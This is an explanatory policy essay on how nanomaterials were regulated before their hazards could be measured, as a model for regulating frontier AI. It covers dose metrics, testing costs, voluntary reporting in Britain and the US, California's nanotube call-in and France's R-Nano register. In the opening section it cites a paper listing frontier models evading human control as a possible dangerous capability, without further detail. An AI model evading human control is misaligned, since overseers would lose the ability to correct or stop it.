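# Regulating frontier AI before its hazards can be measured: what the nanomaterials record shows

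## Why nanomaterials and frontier models were regulated before their hazards were known

Engineered nanomaterials are materials deliberately made with structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in its *Fact Sheet* on nanoscale materials, puts the width of a human hair at 80,000 to 100,000 nanometres. Engineered nanomaterials include carbon nanotubes (hollow threads of pure carbon), quantum dots (tiny fluorescent crystals) and very fine powders of familiar substances such as silver, zinc oxide and titanium dioxide. At this size a substance can be stronger, lighter or more reactive than it is in bulk. Manufacturers were selling such materials well before toxicologists knew much about them. *Review of the OSHA Framework for Oversight of Occupational Environments* (Choi and Ramachandran, 2009) cites an online inventory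 of March 2006 that listed 475 consumer products whose makers advertised nanotechnology. It also reports that about 64 of the roughly 30,000 papers on nanotechnology that appeared in 2005 dealt with health and safety.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines the term for regulators as a highly capable model, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Its examples include enabling a non-expert to design and make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do such things or help people do them. Testers give tasks to the model, or to people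 using it, and judge the results.

Governments began making rules for nanomaterials in about 2005 and for frontier models in 2023, in both cases before they had reliable tests of the danger. In chemical safety, hazard is the capacity to cause harm, exposure is contact with the hazard's source, and risk is the likelihood and size of the harm that results from both. A nanotube sealed inside a solid composite may be hazardous but present almost no risk, because nobody breathes it in. For an AI model, capability corresponds roughly to hazard, and exposure depends on who can use the model and under what safeguards.

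### Why ordinary toxicology failed at the nanoscale

In a conventional toxicity study, scientists identify a substance by its chemical composition, give animals or cells increasing amounts of it by weight, and look for the dose at which harm begins. Regulators then turn that dose into a limit, often in milligrams per kilogram of body weight or per cubic metre of air. The method works when composition and mass together predict the effect, and there was good reason to doubt that they do for nanomaterials.

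*Principles for characterizing the potential human health effects from exposure to nanomaterials* (Oberdörster, Maynard and colleagues, 2005) described the spread of nanomaterials as a dilemma for regulators. The EPA-funded working group of toxicologists and materials scientists offered only the elements of a screening strategy because the data did not support a detailed test protocol. One of the group's main concerns was how to measure dose. Biological activity usually rises as particles get smaller, and a likely reason is that the body comes into contact with a particle at its surface.

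The geometry is simple. A sphere of diameter *d* has a surface area of π*d*² and a volume of π*d*³/6. If the material has density *ρ*, the surface area per gram is the area divided by the mass:

area per gram = π*d*² ÷ (*ρ*π*d*³/6) = 6/(*ρd*)

Halving the diameter therefore doubles the surface of each gram. The number of particles in a gram rises faster, with the cube of the shrinkage. For a solid with a density of 4 grams per cubic centimetre, close to that of titanium dioxide, the figures are these:

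| Diameter | Surface area per gram | Particles per gram |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 nm | 1.5 m² | about 480 billion |
| 100 nm | 15 m² | about 480 trillion |
| 10 nm | 150 m² | about 480,000 trillion |

Suppose an air limit allows one milligram of this dust per cubic metre. That milligram has 15 square centimetres of surface at a particle size of 1,000 nanometres, and 1,500 at 10 nanometres. If harm is proportional to surface area, the limit is a hundred times weaker for the smaller particles. The law firm K&L Gates pointed out that many regulatory standards are based on mass and mass concentration, and on the assumption that a lower concentration is less toxic.

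There was some evidence that mass is a misleading measure of dose in practice. Oberdörster and colleagues cited fumes from heated polytetrafluoroethylene, the plastic of non-stick pans, whose nanosized particles cause severe lung inflammation in rats at low mass concentrations. They also cited mineral dusts whose toxic and carcinogenic effects sometimes tracked the area and activity of the particle surface. But they could not name surface area as the correct measure for every material, and they were unsure how much particle number mattered biologically. They advised recording enough to work out the dose by mass, surface area and number. Even that was hard, because one particle of 1,000 nanometres weighs as much as a million particles of 10 nanometres, so a few coarse grains in a sample can ruin a calculation of number from mass.

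Research on asbestos and other fibres had already shown that a fibre's length, thickness and durability affect how much damage it does, and none of these appears in a chemical formula.

Clumping was a more practical problem. When a laboratory stirs a powder of 20-nanometre particles into water or cell-culture fluid, the particles may stick together, exposing cells to clumps hundreds of nanometres wide. These clumps are not equivalent to solid grains of the same width, because their activity may still depend on the fine structure inside them. Scientists can add a coating or a surfactant (a soap-like chemical) to keep the particles apart, but that alters the surface, and Oberdörster and colleagues noted that such treatments had significantly changed where particles went in the body and what they did there. Two laboratories using the same powder could therefore, in effect, test different materials.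 The working group thought it best to measure the particles after they had entered the animal or the culture, but conceded that the methods of the time often did not allow it.

Nanomaterials also come in many forms. A conventional safety file covers one chemical, but nanoscale titanium dioxide can vary in size, shape, crystal structure, coating and surface charge. Five sizes, three shapes and four coatings make sixty combinations. European chemicals law calls a particular nanoscale form of a registered substance a nanoform. A coating can matter as much as the substance beneath it. Well-coated quantum dots of cadmium selenide can be harmless at first, then become toxic to liver cells when the crystal deteriorates and releases cadmium. Oberdörster and colleagues listed nine properties that testers should measure, and said that nobody yet knew enough about the mechanisms to shorten the list.

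Exposure was no easier to estimate. Ryan, Takatori and colleagues, who were regulators in California, reported in *Toward Safe and Sustainable Nanomaterials* (2011) that most protocols for monitoring particles covered larger sizes and that no single method could distinguish engineered nanomaterials from the natural and accidental ones already in soil or water. Standard prediction tools failed too. To estimate whether an ordinary chemical will build up in living things, regulators look at how it divides between water and octanol, an oily alcohol. That ratio is meaningless for nanoparticles, which do not reach an equilibrium between the two liquids, according to *25 years of research and regulation* (2025), a review by staff of the European Commission, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and a consultancy.

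So more data of the usual kind would not have been enough. Ramachandran (2016), in *Assessing Nanoparticle Risks to Human Health*, distinguished doubt about the value of a known quantity from "uncertainties about the choice of the causal mechanisms themselves". A toxicologist who knows that mass is the right measure but has only a rough figure for the harmful dose can refine it with a larger study. If she does not know whether to measure mass, surface area or the number of fibres, a larger study may only give her a more precise measurement of the wrong property.

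The 2025 review cites toxicologists who thought that talk of a new kind of danger went too far, and that many of the supposedly special problems of nanomaterials were already familiar from other chemicals. It also reports that nanoparticles of metals and metal oxides are sometimes, but not always, more toxic than larger particles of the same substance. These are reasons not to treat every nanomaterial as dangerous, but the old tests could not reliably show which ones were harmful. The OECD has since fixed much of the testing toolkit, which took well over a decade.

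### The nanotube experiment of 2008

Carbon nanotubes are thin and needle-like, and scientists have compared them with asbestos since 1998 (Stemp-Morlock, 2009, *What Lies Ahead for Nanotechnology?*). Asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the membrane that lines the lungs and chest. Fibre toxicologists had an explanation for why a fibre's shape matters. Cells called macrophages clear particles from the lung by engulfing them, but they cannot engulf a fibre longer than themselves. The macrophage releases substances that cause inflammation, and the fibre leaves the lung only slowly. If the fibre is also durable, the irritation continues.

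In 2008 researchers tested part of this explanation in mice, in what is now called the Poland study after its first author. They injected multi-walled carbon nanotubes, which are tubes nested inside one another, into the abdominal cavity. Like the chest, that cavity is lined with a mesothelial membrane, which they used as a stand-in for the chest lining. Long nanotubes caused inflammation and granulomas, which are small knots of immune cells that form around material the body cannot remove. The reaction resembled the reaction to asbestos and depended on the length of the tubes.

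The dependence on length was a problem for regulators because long and short nanotubes are both carbon, and a chemical inventory based on composition does not distinguish between them. The researchers said businesses were investing heavily in nanotubes on the assumption that they were no more hazardous than graphite, another form of carbon. They called for more research and great caution before such products reached the market.

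They also called their work a pilot study. Technology Law Source's *A Nano-Mesothelioma False Alarm* (2010), a critique on a law blog, correctly objected that injecting fibres into a mouse's abdomen does not mimic a person breathing them in. Injection does not test whether nanotubes become airborne in a factory, reach the deep lung when inhaled, or travel from there to the lining of the chest. The mice developed inflammation and granulomas, and the link from those to cancer was an extrapolation.

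The critique, though, was aimed at the claim that inhaling long nanotubes will give people mesothelioma. The researchers had concluded only that there was evidence of a hazard for one shape of one material, and they had not measured exposure, so they could not estimate risk. Oberdörster and colleagues had also reported in 2005 that multi-walled nanotubes persist in the deep lung after inhalation and can cause inflammation and scarring there. A regulator reading this evidence in 2008 had good reason to worry about long nanotubes but no basis for setting a numerical limit. Ryan and colleagues listed the resemblance of nanotubes to asbestos among the concerns that led California to begin demanding data on nanomaterials.

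### What it would have cost to test everything

If neither composition nor mass predicts hazard, one option is to test every material separately. Choi, Ramachandran and Kandlikar (2009), in *The Impact of Toxicity Testing Costs on Nanomaterial Regulation*, estimated how much this would cost and how long it would take for the nanomaterials then in production in the United States. Testing would cost $249 million on the optimistic assumption that most were safe and needed only simple screening, and $1.18 billion on the precautionary assumption that all of them needed long-term animal studies. Assuming mid-range corporate research budgets, with a plausible share spent on hazard testing, testing every material thoroughly would take 34 to 53 years, and longer as new materials arrived.

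The figures became well known, but they depend heavily on their inputs. Nanowerk's *Calculating the costs of testing for nanotechnology risks* (2009) describes the method. The researchers collected the size and research spending of 329 US firms and took the price of each test from REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law. Data on how much firms spent on nanomaterials or on studying their hazards were not public, so the researchers used hypothetical scenarios in which firms of different sizes spent different amounts. News coverage, including Nanowerk's, still described testing as taking decades at "current levels of investment", although nobody outside the firms knew those levels.

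The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. If spending $1.18 billion on testing takes 34 to 53 years at a steady rate, the whole industry is spending about $22 million to $35 million a year. By the shares that Choi and Ramachandran give, US corporations spent roughly $2 billion on nanotechnology research of all kinds in 2006, much of it in electronics. Doubling the testing budget would halve the wait. The estimate of decades therefore partly reflects how little firms might be willing to spend, which a government could change by law.

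The number of materials was also uncertain. Choi and Ramachandran used a commercial database that listed 265 nanomaterials, which they called a lower bound because about a third of the manufacturers did not describe their particles in detail. If the cost estimate used a similar number, full testing would cost about $4.5 million per material, a large expense for a start-up with a few employees. The prices came from a law written for chemicals in general, and toxicologists had not yet adapted many of the standard tests to nanomaterials, so firms could have paid the full amount and received results that were hard to interpret.

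Choi and colleagues recommended tiered testing, with inexpensive screening for all nanomaterials and expensive studies only where screening or likely exposure gave cause for concern. A less stringent approach that still took the health risks seriously would lower total costs by about 40 per cent, according to a passage quoted in Technology Law Source's *The Impact of Toxicity Testing Costs on Nanomaterial Regulation* (2009). But the headline figure got more attention than the recommendation. Legal Planet's *Getting Serious About Toxicity Testing* (2009) complained that the estimate had fuelled fears that testing would discourage innovation, especially in very small firms. More than a decade after the original paper, *Adverse outcome pathways as a tool for the design of testing strategies* still estimated that testing the first generation of nanomaterials would take about 50 years, and now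 put the cost at "billions of dollars".

American law made the problem worse by leaving risk assessment largely to agencies that could not afford it. Nanowerk's *Study suggests new regulations needed to govern nanotechnology risks* (2009) explains that the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplaces, lacked both the budget to test nanomaterials and enough toxicity and exposure data from the firms, which had no duty to provide it. Kandlikar concluded there that "the current regulatory system for chemicals is broken", since most chemicals already in workplaces had never been assessed for health risks either.

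### Deciding before the test exists

Regulators needed evidence of hazard to justify restricting nanomaterials, and they needed working tests to get that evidence. To design the tests, scientists had to know which properties of a material mattered, but companies held much of the information that would have helped, and no rule obliged them to share it. Delaying a decision left the materials on sale, so lawmakers had to decide what firms must do before anyone had a test that could justify the requirement. Nanowerk (2010) reported that the researchers Grieger, Baun and Owens had called for an international research programme on how to make timely decisions in this position, and for health and environmental surveillance as a safety net in the meantime.

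Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged the same circular problem in 2023. They defined frontier models by what such models *could* do, because many of the practices they proposed apply before anyone knows that a model is dangerous. The models then in use did not yet appear to them to have capabilities that posed severe risks, but they thought nobody could reliably predict which later models would, and they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. When the EPA ordered firms to report on nanoscale materials in 2017, it similarly stated that collecting the information did not mean it had concluded that the materials cause harm.

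A rule of this kind still needs a boundary, and officials who cannot measure hazard have to use a proxy threshold, which is a limit set on something easier to measure. For nanomaterials it was size, usually 100 nanometres. For AI, Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with the amount of computation used to train a model. Both measures can fail to track hazard. The 2025 review acknowledges that a hard cut-off at 100 nanometres may not reflect the full range of risk, and notes that the pharmaceutical industry uses 1,000 nanometres. Anderljung and colleagues warned that computation alone would not be an adequate measure for long, because better data and algorithms can also produce a leading model.

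Officials who have drawn such a boundary can choose among several instruments. Under voluntary reporting, they ask firms for information and the firms decide whether to answer. A register places a standing legal duty on firms to declare what they make, import or sell. A data call-in is a legal order to named firms, or to a class of firms, to hand over specified information by a set date. California issued one in 2009, in letters to producers and importers of carbon nanotubes. Conditional approval lets a firm sell or use something if it applies certain controls and, often, produces data later. A precautionary default is a rule that applies while data are missing, such as a ban, a labelling requirement or an exposure limit.

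Voluntary reporting, registers and call-ins give officials information to study while the product stays on the market. Conditional approvals and precautionary defaults let officials restrict its use before they have that information. The 2023 proposals for AI included measures similar to several of these, starting with industry self-regulation, followed by registration and reporting duties, and possibly a requirement that developers obtain a licence before deploying a frontier model.

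## Voluntary reporting of nanomaterials, 2005 to 2010

The British and American governments began by asking firms to volunteer data, much as governments sought voluntary commitments from AI developers in 2023. In Britain, the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) ran a Voluntary Reporting Scheme from September 2006 to September 2008. In the United States, EPA ran its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program from January 2008 to December 2009. Officials in both countries wanted to know what firms were making, how people might be exposed to it and what was known about its hazards. EPA learned a fair amount about what firms were making but very little about hazards.

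### Why officials asked first

Defra published its plan for consultation in March 2006 and received 37 replies. Most respondents supported a voluntary scheme, but several wanted a compulsory one and thought it would cost little more. Defra (2006) refused because it did not have "sufficient evidence on which to justify a mandatory reporting scheme". Officials also argued that a voluntary scheme would not delay data collection, and they wanted to keep the burden on small firms low.

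Defra's argument about evidence was weaker than its argument about speed. A government should have some evidence of harm before it bans a product, but a duty to report takes up only some of a manufacturer's staff time. Defra wanted much the same evidence before requiring reports, though it hoped that firms' reports would supply part of it. It did act quickly, launching the voluntary scheme about six months after opening the consultation.

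Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering (2006) gave the plan qualified support. They warned that data from volunteers might be unrepresentative and that nobody yet knew what information would be needed to determine the risks. They advised Defra to make reporting compulsory "without delay" if few firms took part.

In the United States, EPA lacked data on nanomaterials partly because of how it identifies chemicals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the country's main chemicals law, a firm must notify EPA before it makes a chemical that is not on the agency's inventory. EPA distinguishes chemicals by molecular identity, not particle size, so a firm could start making a nanoscale version of a listed substance without filing a notice. Carbon nanotubes did need a notice, because EPA considered them a different chemical from graphite. According to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials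 Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), the agency chose a voluntary programme to learn quickly what was on the market and to encourage safe handling.

An advisory committee had outlined such a programme for EPA in November 2005. In *Nano Confessions*, committee member Richard Denison, a scientist at the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, recalled that a diverse group of stakeholders had urged EPA to limit the basic stage to six months and to draft compulsory rules at the same time as a backstop. EPA drafted no such rules and kept accepting basic reports after the six months.

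### Thirteen responses in Britain

Defra defined its scheme broadly. It asked about free nanomaterials, meaning those not fixed in a solid, with at least two dimensions of up to 200 nanometres. Officials chose twice the usual size limit because they accepted that novel effects can occur in larger particles. They set no minimum tonnage and invited universities and waste handlers to report as well as manufacturers, importers and users. The form was long, but Defra wanted only data that respondents already had and did not expect anyone to fill in every field. It promised to keep submissions confidential unless the owner agreed to disclosure.

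Few organisations replied. By April 2007 Defra had received six submissions, four from industry and two from academia, and expected more, according to Bergeson's *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (2007). By the autumn it had nine. Bergeson's *DEFRA Will Publish Revised VRS Guidance* (2007) reports that Defra began revising its guidance after a government advisory committee concluded that the guidance needed improving. The total was still nine in May 2008. By then Defra was funding a telephone survey of companies and researchers, and offering advice by phone or site visits to anyone willing to submit data, according to Bergeson's *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (2008).

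Some accounts give a final total of 11 responses, the figure in Defra's seventh quarterly report, but the UK Government (2009) put it at 13 in its reply to the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an official advisory body. On that count, Defra had received almost three times as many comments on its plans for the scheme as responses to the scheme itself.

John Roberts, a Defra official, admitted to a parliamentary committee in March 2009 that the scheme had "not been terribly successful". In his evidence, printed in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Nanotechnologies and Food* (2010), he pointed to a conflict between the government's interest in knowing what firms were doing and the firms' wish to keep new developments confidential. Lord Crickhowell, a member of the committee, imagined a company that had found a way to make smoother ice cream and would not want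 its competitors to know. Defra had promised confidentiality from the start, but this was evidently not enough. Firms may have distrusted the promise, or they may have seen nothing to gain by reporting.

### What EPA requested and received

EPA divided its programme into two parts. Under the Basic Program, it asked manufacturers, importers, processors and users for existing information on each material's physical and chemical properties, hazards, uses and likely exposures, and on the precautions they took. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program*, the web page inviting firms to take part, set a target date of 28 July 2008 and offered an optional 16-page form. Under the In-Depth Program, firms would sponsor new tests on representative materials, following a plan agreed with EPA.

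To recruit participants, EPA staff approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations by letter, by telephone and in person, and gave presentations at more than 30 meetings. Sixteen companies and associations had reported by the July date. By 8 December 2008, 29 had reported, covering 123 materials, and seven more had promised to. Even if EPA had contacted all 29 directly, fewer than one in five of those it approached had reported. Four companies had joined the In-Depth Program, all with carbon nanotubes or carbon nanoparticles.

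Most participants described their materials' properties and uses, the basic manufacturing process and the precautions they took. Very few sent toxicity studies or studies of environmental fate, which track where a material goes and how it changes after release. Many marked some information as confidential, which limited what EPA could publish.

Firms may have withheld studies, or they may have had none. EPA requested only existing data under the Basic Program, so a company that had never tested its product had no results to send. Denison took the shortage as confirmation that few nanomaterials, if any, had been studied enough. He was probably right about many of them, but an empty field in a form doesn't show whether a firm withheld data or had none. Defra had tried to distinguish the two by asking respondents to indicate when they held data they did not wish to disclose.

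### Why EPA's coverage figures differ

EPA knew of no complete list of the nanomaterials on sale, so its staff used two public databases to estimate how much of the market the reports covered. One was Nanowerk's catalogue of nanomaterials for sale, and the other was an inventory of consumer products kept by the Woodrow Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington.

They first removed materials outside the programme's scope and those that TSCA treated as new chemicals, including nanotubes. That left 1,332 materials in the Nanowerk catalogue, made from 199 chemicals. They counted a chemical as commercially relevant if the catalogue listed at least five forms of it, because chemicals with only one or a few forms were often made to order or available only for research. A chemical in the consumer inventory counted if it appeared in at least one product. Finally, they combined both lists with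 the reports firms sent by 1 September 2008.

Firms were probably selling 91 chemicals in nanoscale form. Participants had reported 28 of them, but for 13 of those they had reported only research materials. That left 15 chemicals for which they had reported commercial production.

| What EPA counted | Estimated total | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing chemicals made at the nanoscale, including for research | 234 | 34 | 15% |
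| Existing chemicals probably sold in nanoscale form | 91 | 28 | 31% |
| The same 91, counting only reports of commercial production | 91 | 15 | 16% |
| Individual nanoscale materials probably on sale | no single figure given | – | about 10% |

EPA wrote that firms had failed to report "nearly two-thirds" of the chemicals on sale, although 63 out of 91 is 69 per cent.

Coverage was much lower for materials than for chemicals because one chemical can be sold in many forms. EPA counted titanium dioxide particles of 10 and 20 nanometres, with the same crystal structure, as two materials but one chemical. If firms sold ten chemicals in ten forms each and reported three forms each of three chemicals, they would have reported 30 per cent of the chemicals but only 9 per cent of the materials. The Nanowerk catalogue listed nearly seven materials for each existing chemical, while the programme's participants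 reported about two. Because composition is a poor guide to hazard at the nanoscale, the share of materials reported is a better measure of how well EPA could assess safety.

The estimates are rough. The databases included foreign suppliers and products outside TSCA, such as cosmetics, and omitted some suppliers and materials. EPA also could not verify that every advertised "nano" product contained a nanomaterial. But only a very large error would change the overall finding. Even if only half of the materials that EPA counted were on the American market, participants would have reported only about a fifth of them.

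### The dispute over success

In January 2009, EPA concluded that the programme, then at its halfway point, "can be considered successful". The agency had obtained considerable information in less than a year. Firms had reported 12 of the 14 nanomaterials that the OECD had selected for a shared international testing programme. The reports also helped staff identify several companies that had not filed legally required notices for nanotubes or fullerenes, which are hollow cages of carbon.

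EPA's staff also learned how to organise a report on a nanomaterial, what precautions firms were taking and which materials were still in research. This helped prepare them to write a rule, because a regulator that does not know which properties to ask about, or how manufacturers describe their products, can easily draft a reporting requirement that produces unusable answers.

The Environmental Defense Fund drew the opposite conclusion from the same report. In *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009), the group's Denison accused the agency of having "squandered precious time" on an approach its advisers had warned would not be enough. The group stressed that the submissions covered under 10 per cent of commercial materials and one-seventh of the chemicals involved. The one-seventh figure is lower than EPA's 31 per cent because it also counts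 chemicals made at the nanoscale only for research. The group added that EPA could not tell whether a participant had reported all of its materials or only some, a problem the group had predicted when EPA was designing the programme.

EPA conceded most of these facts, including that many submissions lacked exposure or hazard data and that "most companies are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials". In 2005 its advisory committee had proposed judging a voluntary programme partly by the participation rate and the amount and quality of the information. EPA listed participation and the amount of information among the things that still had to improve. The programme succeeded as a survey of what some firms were making, but EPA had launched it to provide a firmer scientific basis for regulatory decisions, and on that test the Environmental Defense Fund had the better argument.

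### From requests to legal powers

The two governments responded differently to the gaps. In Britain, the Royal Commission recommended that Defra make reporting mandatory. The UK Government favoured a revised, simpler scheme that could prepare firms for a possible reporting requirement under REACH. It had not settled the design by June 2009. It said it would reconsider mandatory reporting if it chose another voluntary scheme and industry did not respond. The national academies had advised a quicker change three years earlier.

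Section 8(a) of TSCA allowed EPA to order firms to report on production, uses and exposures. Section 4 allowed it to require tests, which mattered because firms could not report toxicity studies that no one had done. EPA's plans in January 2009 reflected this difference. It would consider using section 8(a) to fill the gaps in the Basic Program, and section 4 because so few firms had joined the In-Depth Program.

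EPA ended the programme in December 2009 because of the limited response, according to *EPA Needs to Manage Nanomaterial Risks More Effectively* (2011), a report by the agency's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General. The inspectors gave the same totals as the interim report, 29 participants and 123 materials, so either almost nobody joined in the final year or the inspectors reused the earlier count.

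*Nanotechnology* (2010), a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that Australia had chosen voluntary data collection and Canada was planning compulsory collection. GAO warned that until EPA's planned regulations took effect, products might be reaching the American market without an EPA review of all the available information on their risks.

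In October 2010 EPA sent the White House budget office a proposal to require firms to give 90 days' notice before making certain new nanoscale materials. It also drafted a rule under section 8(a) to collect information on materials already on sale, including production volumes, manufacturing methods, exposures, releases and existing safety data. Both were still awaiting approval in December 2011. The EPA Office of Inspector General's list of pending rules for industrial chemicals did not include a general testing requirement under section 4, although toxicity data had been one of the main gaps.

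EPA did not issue the reporting rule until 2017. If officials had begun drafting it alongside the voluntary programme, as Denison and others urged in 2005, firms might have started reporting several years earlier.

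## Compulsory data call-ins and registers, 2009 to 2026

In 2009, while EPA's voluntary programme was still running, California ordered carbon nanotube producers to answer questions. France opened a national register of nanomaterials in 2013, and EPA issued a federal reporting rule in 2017. All three made reporting compulsory, but they differed in whom they covered and how much useful information they produced.

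Response rate, coverage and usability measure different things. The response rate is the share of firms required to report that do so. Coverage is the share of the materials on the market that the reports describe. Usability is the share of the reported data that a risk assessor can work with. Suppose every firm required to report does so, the reports describe 80 per cent of the materials on sale, and a tenth of those descriptions are usable. The response rate is 100 per cent, but officials have usable descriptions of only about 8 per cent of the materials on sale.

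| | California call-in, 2009 | French register, from 2013 | US rule, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Named producers and importers of carbon nanotubes, including research bodies | Manufacturers, importers and distributors, including laboratories | Manufacturers, importers and processors |
| Lower limit | None | 100 grams a year of each substance | Some small firms exempt |
| How often | Once, within 365 days | Every year | Once for each new form of a material |
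| What they must report | Answers to six sets of questions | Identity and properties, quantities, uses, professional customers | Existing information on properties, uses, exposure and health effects |
| Can officials order new toxicity tests? | Apparently not | No | No |
| What came back | 23 responses to 26 letters | 52,000 reports for 2013 to 2017 | 90 notifications by May 2025 |

### California's nanotube letters

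In 2009 California's Department of Toxic Substances Control sent 26 formal letters about carbon nanotubes under a 2006 state law that lets agencies demand specified information from anyone who makes a chemical or imports it into the state. Staff searched public databases, journals and trade reports to find producers and importers, and held workshops and meetings to explain what they wanted. Ryan and colleagues, who worked at the department, report that 23 companies and other organisations (88 per cent) answered. By contrast, fewer than one in five of those that EPA approached had reported to its voluntary programme.

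Officials asked who bought the nanotubes, in what quantities and for which products. They also asked how firms detected nanotubes in the workplace and the environment, how much they expected to be present there, what they knew about the nanotubes' safety, how they protected workers, and whether their waste counted as hazardous under state law. The department set no minimum quantity and included research laboratories. It had a practical reason to include laboratories. Ryan and colleagues cited a survey in which about 24 per cent of nanomaterials researchers used no general protective equipment, such as a fume hood, and about 85 per cent disposed of nanomaterials without special procedures.

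Because the department chose the recipients, it knew exactly who had failed to answer. But it could not tell whether its list was complete, since an importer missing from it would never have received a letter. Many of the state's nanotechnology businesses were start-ups with fewer than ten employees, and some had only a sales office in California and a factory overseas, which probably made the list hard to compile.

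The response rate is also a poor measure of how usable the responses were. Several questions were about what a firm knew, so a company that had never studied the safety of its nanotubes could say so and still count as a respondent. The department was still reviewing the responses in 2011, and Ryan and colleagues gave no figure for how many contained hazard data.

In late 2010 the department began a second call-in, covering quantum dots and nanoscale titanium dioxide, cerium oxide, zinc oxide, silver and iron. This time it focused on physical and chemical properties, such as size distribution, surface area and solubility, and on the methods firms used to measure them. Officials knew that few suitable methods existed and hoped manufacturers would help supply them.

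### The French register

France's register, R-Nano, began with a commitment to make firms declare nanoparticles in products for the general public. The commitment came out of a national environmental consultation, the Grenelle de l'environnement. The French government wanted to go further than the European Commission, which concluded in 2008 that existing EU law largely covered the risks of nanomaterials. Parliament turned the commitment into a reporting duty in laws of 2009 and 2010. But the decree of 2012 left out businesses that sell directly to consumers, and the register does not identify consumer products, according to ANSES's *Exploitation des données issues de la déclaration annuelle des substances à l’état nanoparticulaire* (2025). ANSES, the French agency for food, environmental and occupational health, manages the register for the environment ministry.

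Since January 2013, anyone in France who makes or imports at least 100 grams a year of a substance in nanoparticle form, or distributes that much to professional users, has had to report it annually to the R-Nano register. EU chemical registration starts at one tonne, ten thousand times as much. The low threshold gave France much better coverage. When ANSES, the French health and safety agency, searched EU registration files for nanomaterials, it found very few mentions, while firms had reported more than 300 chemical categories of them to R-Nano.

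The agency received 52,000 reports for 2013 to 2017, but several reports can cover the same material. When a manufacturer sells a powder through a chain of distributors, each of them files a report on it. Distributors are the largest group of reporting firms, and in 2025 the average French firm filed 8.3 reports and the busiest filed 133, according to the environment ministry's annual study, *Éléments issus des déclarations des substances à l’état nanoparticulaire* (2026).

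No one can calculate a response rate for the French register, because no list exists of the firms that ought to report. The number of firms reporting fell from 1,490 in 2014 to 1,092 in 2025. Some may have stopped handling nanomaterials, merged or switched to other substances, and others may still handle them but have stopped reporting. The totals do not show how many firms are in each group.

### Why most of the data were unusable

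ANSES audited the reports for 2013 to 2017. According to its *Nanomaterials* (2020), it could not use 90 per cent of the data on characteristics such as particle size, specific surface area and surface charge, and only 10 per cent of the information on use was correct. Size, surface area and surface charge were all on Oberdörster and colleagues' list of properties to measure. France therefore knew a good deal about which chemicals firms were handling at the nanoscale, and in what tonnages, but much less about the particles themselves.

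The main cause was the ministry's decision, when the online form opened, to let firms declare that they did not have information on a substance's identity, as long as they gave a reason. An order of August 2012 had made nearly all of that information compulsory. The ministry wanted to make reporting easier, and there was a case for that in 2013, when many firms had never measured their particles and laboratories disagreed about how to do it. A strict form might have kept some firms out of the register. But the ministry left the option on the form until after the audit, even though ANSES had warned it about blank and incoherent entries in the early years.

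Checking was also weak. The software could verify that a firm had filled in a field, and ANSES later programmed it to reject zero and negative values, but neither check could catch a plausible but wrong number. Nobody systematically examined whether the data were accurate or made scientific sense. The ministry ran one inspection campaign, limited to industrial sites that already needed environmental supervision.

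Errors also spread from one report to the next. A supplier can give customers its report number, and customers who enter it import the supplier's data on the substance. Under the rules, a distributor that does this sees only the chemical name, so it cannot notice a mistake in the other data. If ten distributors import a manufacturer's report with the wrong surface area, and five more distributors import each of theirs, the error appears in 61 reports. According to the ministry's study, 92 per cent of reports in 2025 contained at least one imported number.

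A fairly small number of bad reports at the top of supply chains could therefore account for much of the 90 per cent figure, which does not mean that nine firms in ten made mistakes of their own. Correcting those reports would also correct many others, and ANSES has suggested that inspectors concentrate on them.

ANSES also criticised the register's confidentiality rules, which by default protect quantities, customers' names and everything about a substance's identity except its chemical name. Secrecy reduces the number of people who might notice an error, and it keeps good data from those who could use them.

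### The form since 2022

The ministry tightened the form from 1 January 2022. French producers and importers must now supply certain physical and chemical data before they can submit a report, and importers can no longer leave gaps on the grounds that their supplier gave them no information. The ministry also removed "not applicable" from the lists of uses. Distributors can still declare that information is unavailable, and firms can still leave out the quantities they import or distribute if they justify the omission.

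It is still unclear whether the data have improved. The ministry's January 2026 study reported no further changes to the system and no assessment of the 2022 reform. The reason given was that a sound conclusion requires several years of reports, although the ministry already had four years of reports by then.

ANSES's *Impact de la recommandation européenne de définition des nanomatériaux* (2026), a note to three government departments, examined 10,097 reports filed in 2022, the first year of the new form. ANSES wanted to find out which reports would drop out of the register if France adopted the EU's newer definition of a nanomaterial. Surface-area data were missing from 2,722 reports, or 27 per cent, and many of the values that firms did enter were implausible. These data cover one property in one year, so they do not show how the 90 per cent figure has changed. ANSES thought the reforms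 had brought some progress, but a gap in more than a quarter of reports is large when surface area is one of the properties most likely to be the right measure of dose.

The same exercise shows that whether data are usable depends on the question. Despite the gaps, ANSES was confident that 9,062 of the reports would stay in the register, because it could often tell from the chemical family or from whether the product was a powder. Those details would not let a toxicologist calculate a dose by surface area without the missing numbers.

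The form does not collect the information needed to assess exposure. A company that reports ten tonnes of titanium dioxide for paint and sunscreen does not have to state how much goes into each, or how many of its workers handle the powder. In 2025 ANSES recommended separate reports for each site, with the number of workers potentially exposed and the amounts released in waste and smoke. It also wanted to extend reporting to finished products, which would bring the register closer to the promise of 2008.

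R-Nano has still been useful. Public health bodies have requested extracts from it more than 28 times since 2013, including to study construction workers' exposure to titanium dioxide. ANSES also drew on the register when it proposed an EU hazard classification for that substance. An assessor can learn from a report which industries handle a chemical, and roughly how much of it, even if the report has no surface-area figure.

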